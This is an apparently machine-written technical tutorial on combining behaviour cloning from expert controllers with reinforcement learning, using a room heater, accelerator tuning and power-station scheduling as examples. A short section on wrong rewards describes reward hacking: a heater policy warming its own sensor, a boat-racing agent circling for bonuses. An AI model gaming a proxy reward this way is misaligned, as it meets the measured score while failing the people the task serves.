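# Behaviour cloning from expert controllers as a guide for reinforcement learning when the reward is hard to specify

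## Rewards, expert controllers and learning by imitation

Behaviour cloning builds a controller by copying one that already works. Someone records what the existing controller does in many situations, and a neural network learns to predict its choices. Reinforcement learning instead builds a controller by trial and error, using a numerical score called the reward. Engineers combine the two when a task already has an acceptable controller but no reward that covers everything the task requires. The copied actions then guide the trial and error, at least for a while, and may pass on habits and precautions that nobody wrote into the reward. How reliably they do so varies a good deal between applications.

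### States, actions and returns

A room heater can illustrate the terms. Every ten minutes, a small computer reads some measurements and sets the heater to one of five power levels, from 0 (off) to 4. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the *state* as a minimal set of variables that, together with the future inputs, determines how the system will evolve, regardless of what happened earlier. Air temperature alone is not the full state, because two rooms at 18 °C warm at different rates if one of them has cold walls. A thermostat that reads only air temperature has an *observation*, a partial view of the state, and designers often compensate by also giving it the last few readings.

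The *action* is the level the computer picks. A *policy* gives each state a probability for each action: at 17 °C on a winter morning it might put 0.7 on level 4 and 0.3 on level 3. After every action comes a *reward* $r_t$, a single number, for instance minus the distance in degrees from 20 °C. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which Anzalone (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, writes as

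$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, so the heater's policy takes account of roughly the next 17 hours. Using electricity at five in the morning can therefore be worthwhile if it makes the room warm at seven.

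Nobody tells the learner which level was right, so it has to try levels and see what return follows. This is called *exploration*. Even in the heater example, one day holds 144 decisions, which gives $5^{144}$ possible sequences, or about $10^{100}$. Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to estimate the return that would follow each action in a given state, then takes the action with the highest estimate, except that it picks some actions at random during training. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's probabilities directly, raising those of actions that did better than expected. It also removes the incentive for any single update to move the policy far from the one that gathered the data.

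### Why a reward can be hard to write

A policy trained on the reward above would heat an empty house all day. Adding the cost of electricity helps, but then someone has to decide how many pence a degree of comfort is worth, and Anzalone warns that such weighted sums are sensitive to the weights and can miss good trade-offs. Occupants also care about stuffy air, but the room has no sensor for it. Most householders would not think to mention that the heater should not click on and off all night beside a sleeping child until a policy made it do so. An *external requirement* is a condition like these that the system must respect but its reward does not include.

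Particle accelerator operators steer and focus the beam by adjusting magnets and other equipment, which they call tuning. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 control-room operators at Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory. What counted as a good beam was partly subjective and differed between experiments. Alarms and requests from experimenters prompt most of the tuning. Otherwise, operators decide how finely to tune the beam, and by one account they are pickier on quiet shifts. The guide also mentions that operators keep in their heads a distinction between expected and preventable beam loss. A reward that penalised all loss equally would ignore this distinction. All 15 named experience on the job as their main resource for interpreting what the control system shows them. However, the interviews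 were for interface design, and nobody asked the operators to write down an objective. A patient interviewer might be able to draw out some of their tacit knowledge.

Even when an objective can be measured, deciding what level is good enough can take judgement. At SLAC, a national laboratory in California, operators tune an X-ray laser with 27 parameters and can measure the brightness of its beam. *Network Models of Expertise in the Complex Task of Operating Particle Accelerators* (Rahman, Shtalenkova and colleagues, 2024) describes them as aiming for an acceptable threshold rather than the maximum, with the threshold depending on past data, the present configuration and the time available. The paper gives this as background to the task, not as a finding of its analysis. A reward equal to brightness would not account for the time spent on small final improvements.

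*Reversing the Lens* (Rahman, Mishra and Hu, 2025), a follow-up study, compared the log entries of novices with those of people who had more than four years' experience. Both sorted the parameters into nearly the same three groups, but the parameters within each group were more closely linked in the experienced people's entries. This would fit a skill that lies more in combining adjustments than in any list an operator could recite. The evidence is indirect because the logs record which parameters people mentioned together, not what they did with them.

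Sometimes a written objective works well enough. For a tuning task at the ARES accelerator in Hamburg, *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* (2023) uses the mean absolute error between the observed beam and a target beam over four beam parameters. A human operator chooses the target, which still takes tacit knowledge, but the learning algorithm does not have to handle that part of the job.

### A wrong reward and an uninformative one

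A reward can be wrong, or it can be right but nearly useless to learn from. These two faults are easy to confuse because both produce a poor policy, but they need different remedies.

Suppose the temperature sensor hangs just above the heater. A policy rewarded for a reading of 20 °C can keep the sensor warm while the far side of the room stays at 15 °C. The reading is the *proxy reward*, which the agent trains on, and the comfort of the room is the *true reward*, which is what the designers want. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy while doing worse on the true reward. Anzalone recalls a boat-racing agent that circled to collect bonus items and never finished the race. Anzalone also points out that a beam-tuning agent could go wrong in a similar way, by improving the share of particles that get through while neglecting emittance, a measure of how spread out the beam is.

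Suppose instead that the householder gives one mark at the end of the month: 1 if nobody complained and the bill stayed within budget, 0 otherwise. That may be exactly what the householder wants. But the mark comes after 4,320 decisions with no indication of which ones mattered, and a cold snap can turn a 1 into a 0 whatever the policy did. The reward is correct, but sparse and noisy. An ideal optimiser would end up with the right behaviour, so the only difficulty is optimising the reward in practice.

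Reward shaping, a standard remedy for sparse rewards, brings out the difference. It adds a hint at every step,

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the action and $\Phi$ is any score of how promising a state looks. Summed over an episode with discounting, the hints cancel in pairs, each $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ against the $-\Phi(s)$ of the following step. Only a term from the start and a term from the end remain. If $\Phi$ is zero at the end, what is left depends on the starting state alone, and no action can change it. Shaping therefore leaves the best policies exactly as they were. For a sparse reward this is the attraction of the method; for a wrong reward it is no use at all, because there the best policies are the problem.

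How a teacher can help also depends on what is wrong with the reward. If the reward is right but sparse, the learner needs the teacher's actions only until it can reach the places where rewards occur. If the reward is wrong, the teacher's actions carry information that the reward lacks, and further training on the reward alone will tend to erase it. Real tasks often have some of both faults, which makes it hard to tell in advance how long to keep using the teacher's actions.

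### What a teacher can supply

An *expert controller* is any rule, optimiser, trained policy or human operator that already does the task acceptably. It is the *teacher* when it supplies actions to imitate, and the policy being trained is the *student*. The teacher need not be optimal.

A thermostat is one of the simplest expert controllers. Accelerators and much other machinery use a more elaborate feedback rule, the PID controller, which computes a correction from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. An optimiser searches for its action. For example, a heating optimiser might use tomorrow's weather forecast and electricity prices to find the cheapest schedule that keeps the room above 19 °C. Trained policies can also serve as experts. In policy distillation, which Anzalone discusses as a way to fit controllers onto fast chips, engineers first train a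 large network without regard to hardware, then train a compact one to reproduce its action probabilities. Human experts usually demonstrate by operating the system themselves, for instance with a joystick or keyboard.

Training depends heavily on whether the teacher can supply an action for any state on request. Some teachers provide only a record of the states they visited and the actions they took. Others can serve as what Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, calls an oracle, a source that returns an action for whatever state the learner presents. A thermostat's formula works as well for a room at 5 °C as for one at 19 °C. A trained policy can also return an action for any state, though its output in unfamiliar states may be poor. An optimiser with a model of the system can do so too, but it needs a new computation each time. An optimiser that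 tries settings on the real machine has to finish its search before it has an action to copy. People can answer, but slowly, and probably with less confidence about situations they would never have steered into.

A learner cannot query an archive, and the archive may hold less useful data than its size suggests. The SLAC logs contain about 350,000 entries from 14 years of operation, of which Rahman and colleagues classed 2,088 as relevant to tuning the laser. These entries are free text, and turning them into states and actions that a network could imitate would be a separate project.

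### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

Behaviour cloning treats the teacher's record as a labelled dataset. For the heater, each row pairs a state with the level the teacher chose, and a network learns to predict the level from the state. The method needs no reward and no exploration. If the teacher always left the heater off at night, the clone can learn that habit from the data without anyone specifying it. The trained policy, before any reinforcement learning, is called an *imitation-only policy*.

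One of the first successes of behaviour cloning was ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University described in 1988. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes its network, which took in an image of 30 by 32 points, passed it through a single hidden layer of five units and used 30 output units to choose among discrete steering actions. If every unit connects to all those in the next layer, the network had fewer than 5,000 connections. It steered Carnegie Mellon's Navlab test vehicles on real roads.

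The weakness of cloning is *compounding error*, in which small mistakes lead the student into states the teacher never showed, where it makes more mistakes. A competent driver, for example, stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few images of the road from the edge. A clone that steers slightly wrong drifts towards the edge, sees images unlike any in its training data, and steers worse.

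Suppose the clone chooses wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$ per step while it stays among the teacher's states, and an episode lasts $T$ steps. If it recovers from each mistake at once, it makes about $\varepsilon T$ wrong choices. In the worst case, every choice after the first mistake is also wrong. A first mistake at step $t$ then leads to about $T - t$ further wrong choices, and adding up over all $t$ gives roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$, which grows with the square of the episode's length. For the heater, with $T = 144$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the clone makes about one wrong choice a week if it recovers at once and about ten a day in the worst case. A real heater is probably close to the first case, since a clone that has learned "colder means more power" will bring the room back to temperature, but a car on a bend has less chance to recover from a mistake.

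More varied data helps, as do demonstrations that start from a bad position and recover. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) addresses the mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the clone reaches. The engineer first trains a clone on the teacher's record, then lets the clone run and records the states it reaches. The teacher labels each of those states with the action it would have taken there. The engineer adds these pairs to the dataset, retrains the clone on all of it, and repeats the cycle. If an early clone lets the room fall to 15 °C, the thermostat's output for 15 °C goes into the dataset, and the next clone has an example to follow. After some rounds, the training states resemble those the clone meets when it runs, so a low training error is some evidence that it will perform well in use.

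DAgger needs an expert it can query many times and a setting where a partly trained learner can safely make mistakes. A simulator with a feedback rule as the expert easily meets both conditions. A hospital ward, or a control room with only archived data, meets neither. DAgger also only improves how well the learner copies the expert, so a mediocre expert produces a mediocre learner.

Inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation are two other families of imitation methods that start from the same demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the teacher's behaviour, then trains a policy on it. Anzalone sees a use for it in accelerator control because operators judge by intuition what makes a good beam. The inference is ambiguous because, for example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the teacher's. The maximum-entropy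 version resolves this by choosing the reward whose policy matches the average features of the demonstrations and is otherwise as random as possible. Adversarial imitation trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the student's states and actions from the teacher's, and rewards the student when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the teacher's. Training has succeeded when the discriminator can no longer tell them apart, which happens when student and teacher have the same *occupancy measure*, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over time. Unlike cloning, which needs only the recorded demonstrations, both approaches normally need the student to act in the environment or a simulator throughout training.

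Cloning is also easy to combine with other training, because it just adds one more term to the loss that the network minimises. AlphaGo, the program that beat a human master at Go, began with a network trained on human games and then improved it by reinforcement learning. The reward in Go, a win or a loss, specifies the goal exactly but arrives only once per game.

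## From a controller's output to a label and a training loss

Many controllers output a number on a continuous scale, but the student in this method chooses from a short list of actions, so an engineer has to turn the controller's number into a label that the student can learn to predict. Suppose the heater's five levels now stand for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of full power, and the teacher, a PID controller, outputs 58%.

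### Hard and soft labels

A *hard label* specifies one correct action. The level nearest to 58% is 50%, so the hard label assigns probability 1 to 50% and 0 to every other level. Rounding changes the power by 8 percentage points here, and by at most 12.5 with these evenly spaced levels.

A *soft label* spreads probability over several actions. One way to build it is to split the probability between the levels on either side of the controller's output so that their weighted average equals that output. For an output of 58 between levels 50 and 75, the upper level gets (58 − 50)/25 = 0.32 and the lower one gets 0.68, which gives an average of 0.68 × 50 + 0.32 × 75 = 58.

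Whether the soft label helps depends on how the student picks its actions after training. If it draws a level at random from its learned probabilities, it delivers 58% on average, but two successive draws differ about 44% of the time, which causes frequent clicking beside the sleeping child. If it always takes the most probable level, it runs at 50%, the same as a student trained on the hard label.

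Soft labels can also express a teacher's preferences. A trained policy has a probability for every action, and an optimiser may have computed a cost for several candidates, which an engineer can convert into probabilities. *Policy Distillation* (2015) points out that a hard-label loss assumes a single correct action at each moment. Some optimal policy always takes a single action in each state, so this assumption is defensible in principle, but a hard label doesn't record that two actions were nearly tied. The students in that work did best with soft labels.

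Discretisation becomes less practical when a system has many actuators. Six heaters with five levels each have 15,625 joint settings. In *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations*, Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2021) controlled a robot hand whose actions have at least 24 dimensions, so even two settings per dimension would give more than 16 million actions. They instead trained a network on human demonstrations to propose a few candidate actions for each state. Ten candidates worked better than 15 or 20. They acknowledge that the best action may not be among the candidates, which with their method depends mainly on the quality of the demonstrations.

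Another approach is to choose the action in stages. *Continuous Control with Coarse-to-fine Reinforcement Learning* (Seo, Uruç and James, 2024) does this for robot arms, using three stages of five intervals each. A heater controller built this way would first choose 40–60%, then 56–60%, then 57.6–58.4%, and apply the midpoint, 58%. It would score 15 intervals in total, whereas a single list of the same precision would need 125.

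A list also has an advantage over predicting the number directly. Dadashi and colleagues show a small grid world in which the demonstrator moves either up or right near the start. A clone that minimises the squared error learns the average and moves diagonally, which the demonstrator never does there. A student with separate probabilities for "up" and "right" can represent both moves.

### Cross-entropy and its gradient

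The student network computes a score $z_a$ for each level. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

If $y(a)$ is the label's probability for level $a$, the *imitation loss* is the cross-entropy

$$L = -\sum_a y(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

With a hard label, only the term $-\ln p(50)$ remains. A student that gives every level a probability of 0.2 has a loss of ln 5 = 1.61 under either label. A student whose loss stays near 1.61 is therefore doing no better than a uniform guess, and one whose loss is well above that is putting most of its probability on the wrong levels.

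The derivative of the loss with respect to each score is very simple:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_a} = p(a) - y(a)$$

For the uniform student and the hard label, the derivative is −0.8 at level 50 and +0.2 at the other four levels. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises the score for level 50 and lowers the rest. With the soft label, the derivative is −0.48 at level 50, −0.12 at level 75 and +0.2 at the other three, so the scores for the levels on either side of 58% both rise.

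Learning from a soft label stops when the student's probabilities equal the label's. The loss is then at its minimum of 0.63, the entropy of the label. With a hard label, the loss reaches its minimum of 0 only at $p(50) = 1$, which a softmax never quite reaches, so every further update makes the student slightly more certain. Because the minimums differ, a hard-label loss of 0.3 doesn't show that a student is a better copy than one with a soft-label loss of 0.65.

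Cross-entropy also doesn't depend on how far a wrong level is from the correct one. Under the hard label, a student that wrongly puts 0.1 of its probability on the 25% level has the same loss as one that puts it on 100%, although the second error heats the room far more. An engineer who wants the loss to reflect this difference can put some of the label's probability on nearby levels.

The training loss can also combine soft and hard labels. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which a small network learns from a large one, recommends a weighted average of the two losses. It softens the large network's probabilities by dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ before the softmax. This scales the soft-label gradients by roughly $1/T^2$, so the soft-label loss must be multiplied by $T^2$ to keep its relative contribution roughly constant when the temperature changes.

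### How imitation narrows exploration

Reinforcement learning finds out only about actions that the student tries, and a clone tries few. The entropy of its policy measures how few:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

Entropy $H$ is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm. A uniform choice among five levels has an entropy of 1.61 nats, and $e^{1.61} = 5$, so $e^H$ can be read as an effective number of actions. If the student after cloning puts probability 0.9 on the teacher's level and 0.025 on each of the other four, its entropy is 0.46 nats, or about 1.6 effective actions.

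The effect multiplies over time. If the steps are independent, ten of them give the clone about 100 effective sequences, compared with 9.8 million for a uniform policy. Over a full day of 144 decisions, the clone has about $10^{29}$ effective sequences and the uniform policy about $10^{100}$. No learner could try them all with either policy, but the clone mostly tries days that look much like the teacher's. If the teacher sometimes earns a sparse reward, the clone will come across it too.

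Improvements that need several departures from the teacher in a row become harder to find. A particular run of three non-teacher actions has probability 0.008 under the uniform policy and about 0.000016 under the clone, 512 times lower. The student may then keep choosing the teacher's actions only because it has never tried the alternative.

A clone can explore less than its teacher. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) say that a clone covers its teacher with coverage $\gamma$ if, in every state, it gives each action at least $\gamma$ times the teacher's probability. The clone may need $1/\gamma$ times as many tries as the teacher to be sure of sampling an action the teacher would take. Suppose the teacher chooses 75% on one in ten mornings of a certain kind, and the record contains five such mornings. The chance that 75% never appears is 0.9⁵, or 59%.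 In that case, a clone built by counting would give 75% probability zero, and fine-tuning that samples only from the clone would never try it. A softmax network would give it some probability, but if that were 0.001 where the teacher's is 0.1, $\gamma$ could be no more than 0.01.

Their remedy is to train the clone on every behaviour consistent with the data, in proportion to its plausibility. In the heater example, with a uniform prior over the teacher's behaviour, five mornings at 50% would give that level a probability of 0.6 and the other four 0.1 each. After 500 such mornings, the probability of 50% would be 0.99. The clone therefore spreads probability more widely across actions where it has less data. Wagenmaker and colleagues report that, on simulated and real robot tasks, this made fine-tuning more efficient without reducing the clone's performance before fine-tuning.

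### Three ways to add reinforcement learning

In pre-training, the simplest method, the engineer clones the teacher and then trains the clone further with reinforcement learning alone, a step called *fine-tuning*. AlphaGo used this method. The teacher determines where the search starts, but nothing in the later loss keeps the student close to the teacher. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2021) remark that pre-training often works badly, especially with algorithms that reward randomness in the policy early on.

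An added loss keeps the teacher present during reinforcement learning:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,L$$

The *imitation weight* $\lambda$ scales the imitation loss. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adds the cross-entropy between teacher and student, weighted by $\lambda$, to give the student a useful signal at every step rather than to make it converge to the teacher. *REPAINT* (2020) adds the same term to PPO, with a weight that decays to zero during training.

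In *REPAINT*, the added loss applies to the states that the student visits, so the teacher must be able to label any of them. With only recordings of the teacher, the engineer can apply the loss to the recorded states, but the student gets no direct guidance in states the teacher never visited. When the loss uses the student's own states, each update changes which states the student visits next, and the usual update formula omits this effect. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) proves that the resulting updates are not the gradient of any fixed loss. They converge in simple cases where the policy is stored as a table, but can oscillate in others.

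The remaining option is to penalise the student for departing from an *anchor policy*, a fixed policy that is usually a clone of the teacher. The anchor can supply probabilities in any state, even if the teacher was a person who recorded only a few hours of data, but those probabilities may be poor in unfamiliar states. Huang and colleagues therefore clone human drivers with several networks and merge the predictions into one distribution. This distribution widens where the networks disagree, which gives the student more freedom where the anchor is unreliable. They try both subtracting the penalty from the student's estimated returns and limiting the divergence from the anchor directly.

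### The two directions of the KL divergence

The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is not symmetric, and its two directions lead to different students. From teacher to student, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,p) = \sum_a y(a)\ln\frac{y(a)}{p(a)} = L - H(y)$$

The label's entropy $H(y)$ does not depend on the student, so differentiating gives $p(a) - y(a)$ again, as for the soft-label cross-entropy. The two losses therefore train the student identically, and only their reported values differ, by 0.63 for the 58% label.

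From student to teacher, the student's probabilities do the weighting:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,y) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{y(a)}$$

The derivative of KL(student‖teacher) with respect to $z_a$ is $p(a)\left[\ln\frac{p(a)}{y(a)} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,y)\right]$. Suppose the label gives probability 0.68 to the 50% level and 0.32 to one other level. If the student always chooses 50%, KL(student‖teacher) is 0.39, but KL(teacher‖student) is infinite because the student never chooses the other level the teacher uses. If the student instead keeps the teacher's proportions but gives 15% of its probability to the remaining three levels, KL(teacher‖student) is 0.16 and KL(student‖teacher) is infinite, because the teacher never uses those three levels.

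KL(student‖teacher) is infinite when the teacher gives zero probability to an action the student might take, so a label that contains zeros cannot be the target in this direction. A cloned network's probabilities can be, because a softmax gives every action a nonzero probability. When the target is the uniform distribution over five actions, the divergence equals ln 5 minus the student's entropy. The entropy bonus in many reinforcement-learning algorithms is therefore a penalty for departing from uniformly random behaviour, as Huang and colleagues note. An imitation penalty replaces the uniform distribution with one that reflects the expert's choices.

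### How large a reward advantage overrides the teacher

Imitation and reward will sometimes disagree, and a case with two actions shows which of them prevails. In one state, the student puts probability $p$ on the teacher's action and $1-p$ on a rival. According to the reward, the rival's return is higher by $\Delta$. With a hard label, the student maximises

$$(1-p)\,\Delta + \lambda \ln p$$

The derivative is $-\Delta + \lambda/p$. It is zero at $p = \lambda/\Delta$, which is a maximum because the second derivative, $-\lambda/p^2$, is negative. If $\Delta$ is no larger than $\lambda$, the derivative stays at or above zero up to $p = 1$, so the student copies the teacher. If $\Delta$ is larger, the student takes the teacher's action with probability $\lambda/\Delta$.

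*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020), a study of the search method in AlphaGo's successors, gives the solutions for any number of actions when the target policy has no zeros. If $Q(a)$ is the estimated return of each action, a KL(teacher‖student) penalty gives $p(a) = \lambda\,y(a)/(\alpha - Q(a))$, where $\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The hard-label result is the limiting case of this formula. A KL(student‖teacher) penalty gives $p(a) \propto y(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$. The paper calls KL(teacher‖student) "reversed", but many other authors use that word for KL(student‖teacher).

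The table gives the probability left on the teacher's action for $\lambda = 0.1$. The soft label and the anchor both assign a probability of 0.9 to that action and 0.1 to the rival action.

| Rival's advantage Δ | Hard label | Soft label, KL(teacher‖student) | Anchor, KL(student‖teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.009 | about 3 × 10⁻⁴³ |

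With cross-entropy, the student's probability $p$ of choosing the teacher's action falls in inverse proportion to the rival action's advantage $\Delta$, whereas with a student-to-teacher penalty it falls exponentially. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) offers an intuition for the slower decline: the best policy equalises estimated return plus a bonus across actions, and the bonus grows as an action becomes rarer. With hard labels, the bonus for the teacher's action is $\lambda/p$, and $p$ falls until the bonus equals $\Delta$.

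Now suppose the reward is wrong, as with the sensor above the heater, and scores a low setting 10 units higher than the teacher's. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the student picks the low setting 99% of the time. To keep the probability of the teacher's action at 0.9, the engineer would need $\lambda = 9$, and the student would then ignore every genuine improvement worth less than 9. With a single weight, the student responds the same way to a genuine improvement and to an equally large error in the reward. To choose the weight well, the designers need some idea of how large the reward's errors are, and they often do not have one.

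The calculation assumes one state, fixed returns and a student that optimises fully. In practice, a network shares its parameters between states, and the student must sample the rival before its advantage can have any effect. Multiplying the reward by ten changes the balance between reward and imitation as much as dividing $\lambda$ by ten, and many PPO implementations rescale their advantage estimates in every batch. The same imitation weight, such as 0.1, can therefore have a different effect in different projects.

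### A margin loss for Q-learning

Deep Q-learning estimates returns and has no action probabilities to compare with a label. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, use a large-margin loss instead:

$$J_E = \max_a\left[Q(s,a) + l(a_E, a)\right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the teacher's action, and $l$ is zero for that action and a positive margin for all others. Suppose the margin is 0.5, and the estimated returns are 3.0 for the teacher's choice of 50%, 3.2 for 75%, 2.8 for 25% and 1.0 for the rest. The largest value inside the brackets is 3.2 + 0.5 = 3.7, for 75%, so the loss is 3.7 − 3.0 = 0.7. Once the estimated return for the teacher's action exceeds every other by at least 0.5, the loss is zero and has no gradient, unlike a hard-label cross-entropy, which keeps pushing the teacher's action further ahead.

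The margin loss solves a problem specific to learning action values from recorded data. The teacher took only some of the possible actions, so the data can't correct the network's estimates for the others. Q-learning updates each estimate towards the reward plus the highest estimate in the next state, so an unfounded high value spreads to the estimates for earlier states. The margin loss keeps the values of the other actions below the value of the teacher's action. Hester and colleagues combine it with one-step and ten-step Q-learning losses and a penalty on large network weights. They apply the margin loss only to the teacher's data, which they never delete, and not to the data the student later gathers.

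In tests on 42 Atari games with human demonstrations, the method outscored the same kind of Q-learning without demonstrations on 41 games over the first million steps, and it eventually beat the best demonstration on 14. The game's score was both the reward and the measure of success, so these experiments show that demonstrations speed up learning from a correct reward, but they do not test whether the margin loss protects against a wrong one.

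A simplified calculation suggests that the margin loss would keep the student on the teacher's action only if no rival action has too large an advantage in estimated return. The calculation uses fixed targets for the estimated returns of the teacher's action and one rival, with the rival's target higher by $\Delta$, and adds the margin loss with weight $\lambda_2$ to the two squared errors. While it is active, the margin loss raises the teacher's estimate by $\lambda_2/2$ and lowers the rival's by the same amount, which reduces the rival's lead to $\Delta - \lambda_2$. The teacher's action therefore has the higher estimate if $\Delta$ is below $\lambda_2$. If $\Delta$ is above $\lambda_2$, the student always chooses the rival except when it explores at random.

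The original loss is slow when there are many actions, because its maximum selects one action at a time from those that violate the margin. *Learning from Pixels with Expert Observations* (2023) describes a strict version that averages over all of them. In the example, 75% and 25% violate the margin by 0.7 and 0.3, so the strict loss is 0.5 and lowers the values of both. Seo and colleagues use the original loss at each stage of their coarse-to-fine choice.

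### What theory says about continuous controllers

The worst case for compounding error in the opening example, about $\varepsilon T^2/2$ wrong choices, assumes that the clone is usually exactly right. That is possible with five levels, but with a continuous dial the clone makes some error at practically every step, even if it is as small as outputting 57.9% instead of 58%.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially. The teacher is deterministic, so it always gives the same action in the same state, and smooth, so its action changes gradually between states. The system is stable, so the effect of any single disturbance dies away. Even so, the paper constructs tasks of $H$ steps in which every smooth, deterministic student's error in use is, up to a ceiling, at least a constant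 times $1.05^H$ times the error attainable on the teacher's own states. For a day of 144 steps, $1.05^{144}$ is about 1,100.

The proof relies on two systems that look identical in the teacher's record. In a simplified version, each system has one variable, whose next value is the action plus either $+\rho$ or $-\rho$ times the present value, with $\rho$ greater than 1. The sign cannot be inferred from the record. If the student responds in proportion to the variable, any correction that stabilises one system amplifies errors in the other. In the full construction, both systems would settle down if left alone, but the student's imitation destabilises one of them. In simulation, random inputs did better than every learned policy. The clone's error in use rose during training while its loss on held-out data fell.

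A student can avoid exponentially growing error on the theorem's tasks if its policy is not smooth, if it commits to several actions at a time, or if its randomness varies with the state, as in the diffusion models now common in robotics. Ordinary cloning is also safe if the teacher's data spread widely enough around its usual path. When the system is unstable without control, however, error grows exponentially on some tasks for every method that learns only from recordings. These worst-case results prove that such tasks exist, but they do not show that heaters or power stations are among them.

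Discretising might seem to avoid the difficulty, since a student can match a level exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the rounding error can itself compound exponentially. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, work out conditions under which it does not. They study a student that learns rounded actions with the hard-label cross-entropy. If the system is stable and the policies' probabilities change gradually with the state, the student's shortfall in total reward is, up to constants and with high probability, at most

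$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + H^2\,\varepsilon_q$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $\varepsilon_q$ is the average rounding error. More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second. Cao and Xie also prove lower bounds in which a term from rounding remains however much data the student has.

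With five levels, the heater's $\varepsilon_q$ can be as large as 0.125 of full power. For $H = 144$, the second term could then reach 2,592, but the most that can be lost in a day is 144, so the guarantee is uninformative. Ignoring constants, it becomes informative at around 72 levels. A real heater may still work well with five, so the formula is more useful as a guide to what makes matters worse, namely long tasks and coarse levels.

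The choice of levels matters as well as their number. Evenly spaced levels are safe in this analysis because similar actions always round to similar levels. A quantiser that learns its representative actions from data can have a small average error on the teacher's states and still send two almost identical actions to very different representatives, so a slight drift can cause a large change in behaviour. Cao and Xie construct a stable system where the cloned policy loses a fixed share of the reward at every step for this reason, even with unlimited demonstrations.

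Their bound does not contradict the 2025 theorem, because a deterministic student on a continuous scale almost never meets the condition that probabilities change gradually. The heater's soft label comes closer to meeting that condition than the hard label does. When the controller's request rises from 58% to 59%, the soft label moves 0.04 of the probability to the upper level, whereas the hard label stays at the lower level until the request reaches 62.5% and then switches to the upper one. Cao and Xie analyse fixed rounding rather than dividing probability between levels, so the comparison is only suggestive.

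They also propose a method that reduces $H^2$ to $H$ in the rounding term. The student learns a model of the system, runs its policy in that model from the true starting state, and applies the resulting actions to the real system without observing its state again. The policy therefore acts only on familiar states, but the method needs an accurate model and a system that can be controlled without feedback.

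Both papers assume that the student learns only from recordings. In reinforcement learning, the student also learns from its own actions, so it can learn to return to the teacher's path when drifting off it lowers the reward. If the drift violates only a requirement that the reward does not measure, training does not teach the student to correct it.

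## Power station scheduling: cloning an optimiser, then fine-tuning

Grid operators plan which power stations to run in each hour, a problem called unit commitment. Optimisers solve it well but slowly, and must start again whenever the forecast changes, so a fast model that copies one would be useful. Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, cloned both an optimiser and a simple rule, fine-tuned the clones, and compared them with agents that had no expert to copy.

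### The task and its two teachers

The data come from an Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) competition and describe a simplified version of the Irish grid. Pramita and O'Sullivan kept the grid's 51 fuel-burning generators, left out the hydro plants and batteries, and assumed perfect forecasts. They trained on 300 instances and tested on 100 others. Each instance lasts 72 hours, and in every hour the student decides which generators should be on.

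These decisions constrain one another. A running generator has a minimum output and a limit on how fast its output can change. Once started or stopped, it must stay on or off for several hours, and a start can cost up to $46,000. After the student chooses which generators to run, a separate program, the dispatcher, divides the demand among them.

The reward is the negative of the total cost, which consists of fuel, start-ups, $12,533 for each megawatt-hour (MWh) of demand left unserved, and a smaller charge for surplus power. One version, which the study calls the clean reward, is identical to the optimiser's objective. The others add penalties meant to discourage running too many generators.

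One teacher is the merit-order rule. It ranks the generators by their average cost at full output and switches on the cheapest until their capacity reaches a set multiple of net demand, which is demand minus wind and solar power. A multiple of 1.1 provides a reserve of 10% of net demand. The other teacher is an exact optimiser that uses mixed-integer linear programming, the industry's standard method, to plan all 72 hours together. It took a median of 52 seconds per test instance, and its schedules ran 12.9 generators on average. The schedules were provably within 0.1% of optimal on 77 of the 100 test instances and within 0.46% on the rest.

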